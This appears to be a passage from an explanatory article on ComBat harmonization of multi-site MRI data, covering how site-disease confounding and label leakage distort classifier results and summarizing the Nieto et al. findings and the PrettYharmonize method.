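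The model assumes that age has the same effect $\beta$ at every site. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) argues that this is often wrong and leads to flawed corrections. A single shift and scale also can't describe scanner effects that vary between people in ways the scale doesn't capture.

### When site and disease coincide

ComBat treats any difference between sites that the listed characteristics don't explain as scanner error. Suppose two sites have identical scanners and the same number of people, and the cortex is 2.60 mm thick in healthy people and 2.40 mm in dementia patients. If 90% of the people at site A and 10% at site B have dementia, the site averages are 2.42 and 2.58 mm. If diagnosis isn't a listed characteristic, ComBat would shift both averages to 2.50 mm. Dementia patients would then average 2.46 mm and healthy people 2.54 mm, so the true difference of 0.20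 mm would shrink to about 0.07 mm.

Including the diagnosis among the known characteristics prevents this when both sites have patients with and without the disease. When all the patients with the disease are at one site and all the healthy people are at another, as in many early COVID-19 collections, you can't tell from the data how much of the difference comes from the scanner. Removing the whole difference then removes the signs of disease along with the shortcut, but leaving the data uncorrected keeps the shortcut.

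Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, tested this on real data by choosing patients so that the site did or did not predict the outcome. The tasks were to detect dementia or mild cognitive impairment from brain MRI, to predict sex from MRI, and to predict survival of septic patients from intensive care records. In the version of the dementia task where site predicted diagnosis, one site had 100 patients and 10 controls and the other had the reverse. The table gives the AUCs, with those for site alone calculated from the numbers of patients.

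| Task | Does the site predict the outcome? | Site alone | No harmonization | ComBat without the outcome | ComBat with the outcome, fitted on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia or impairment | Yes | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Dementia or impairment | No | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sex | Yes | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Sex | No | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Survival in sepsis | Yes | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
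| Survival in sepsis | No | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

When the site predicted the outcome, ComBat run without the outcome as a covariate lowered every score sharply. The test patients came from the same sites, with the same link between site and outcome, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing disease signal and how much from losing the shortcut. When the site didn't predict the outcome, ComBat made almost no difference. Nieto and colleagues suggest that removing the site differences did not make the disease signal clear enough to improve predictions.

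### When the test labels leak into the data

ComBat with the outcome seems to be the best method in the linked rows, but no hospital could use it because harmonizing a new patient's scan requires the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

The harmonization formula shows how the answer gets into the data. Let $y$ be 1 for dementia and 0 otherwise, with effect $\beta$, and leave out the other characteristics. Rearranging gives

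$$x^{\text{ComBat}} = \frac{x - \hat\alpha - \gamma^*}{\delta^*} + \hat\alpha + \hat\beta\, y\left(1 - \frac{1}{\delta^*}\right)$$

If the scale is 1, the last term disappears. With a scale of 1.25 and a dementia effect of −0.20 mm, ComBat makes a region 0.04 mm thinner when the label is dementia, regardless of the scan. This difference is small for one region, but a classifier can combine the differences across 74 brain structures. Several published studies fitted ComBat on all the data before splitting it, which also lets the test labels influence the estimated shifts and scales.

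This leakage adds only about 0.01 to 0.03 in the table, but the effect was larger when the team predicted age from four MRI collections that covered separate age ranges, such as 19 to 26 and 61 to 79. Without harmonization, the average error was 6.2 years. ComBat with the true ages lowered it to 3.8 years when fitted on all the data and to 4.3 when fitted on the training data alone. ComBat without the ages raised it to 15.9, because the model then predicted roughly the average age for everyone.

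Nieto and colleagues propose PrettYharmonize to avoid the leak. It harmonizes each test scan once for every possible label, makes a prediction from each version and trains a second model to combine the predictions. On simulated data where only the site predicted the label, it reduced balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to chance.

Its results on real data are harder to interpret. It scored 0.86 on the linked sepsis test, compared with 0.77 without harmonization, but 0.71 on the unlinked one, compared with 0.72 without. Its age error in the linked test was 4.1 years, worse than the roughly 3.5 years expected from guessing each collection's average age (calculated from the spread of ages). The gains appeared only where identifying the site helped, so they may come partly from the shortcut. A test at a site that supplied no training data could show whether they do, but the team didn't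 run one.

### A hospital that has supplied no scans

Macenko normalization needs only the new slide and a reference, so it can be applied to the first slide from any laboratory. ComBat must estimate a shift and a scale for the new hospital from that hospital's own scans. One patient's scan isn't enough, because a thin cortex measurement could be due to the scanner or the patient.

A small batch of scans gives only a rough estimate of the scanner effect. In the invented example, cortical thickness within a site has a standard deviation of 0.20 mm, so the average of 10 scans has a standard error of about 0.06 mm, nearly a third of the difference between healthy people and dementia patients. The estimate also depends on the mix of patients. If the new hospital runs a memory clinic, many of its patients will have dementia, and ComBat will count part of their cortical thinning as a scanner effect.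 Using only healthy people avoids that problem but requires the hospital to know who is healthy.

Nieto and colleagues mention scanning the same volunteers, or the same artificial object (called a phantom), on each scanner as an alternative that doesn't depend on the patient mix. This can measure the scanner's effect directly, but it costs money and the scanner may drift afterwards.

A test at the new hospital is no longer external if the team estimates the shift and scale from the test patients' scans. The team can instead estimate them from one group of patients and test on another, but the result then applies only to hospitals willing to provide such a group.

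A full test of harmonization would check whether a classifier can still identify the site, and whether disease prediction improves at a hospital that supplied no data. Studies that report both for MRI, CT or radiographs seem to be rare. The nearest example on radiographs is the preprocessing that Trivedi and colleagues tested on COVID-19 detectors, which included contrast adjustment and lung masks. It raised the AUC at the outside hospitals, although the source collection stayed easy to identify. The study's results don't separate the effects of the two steps on the AUC.
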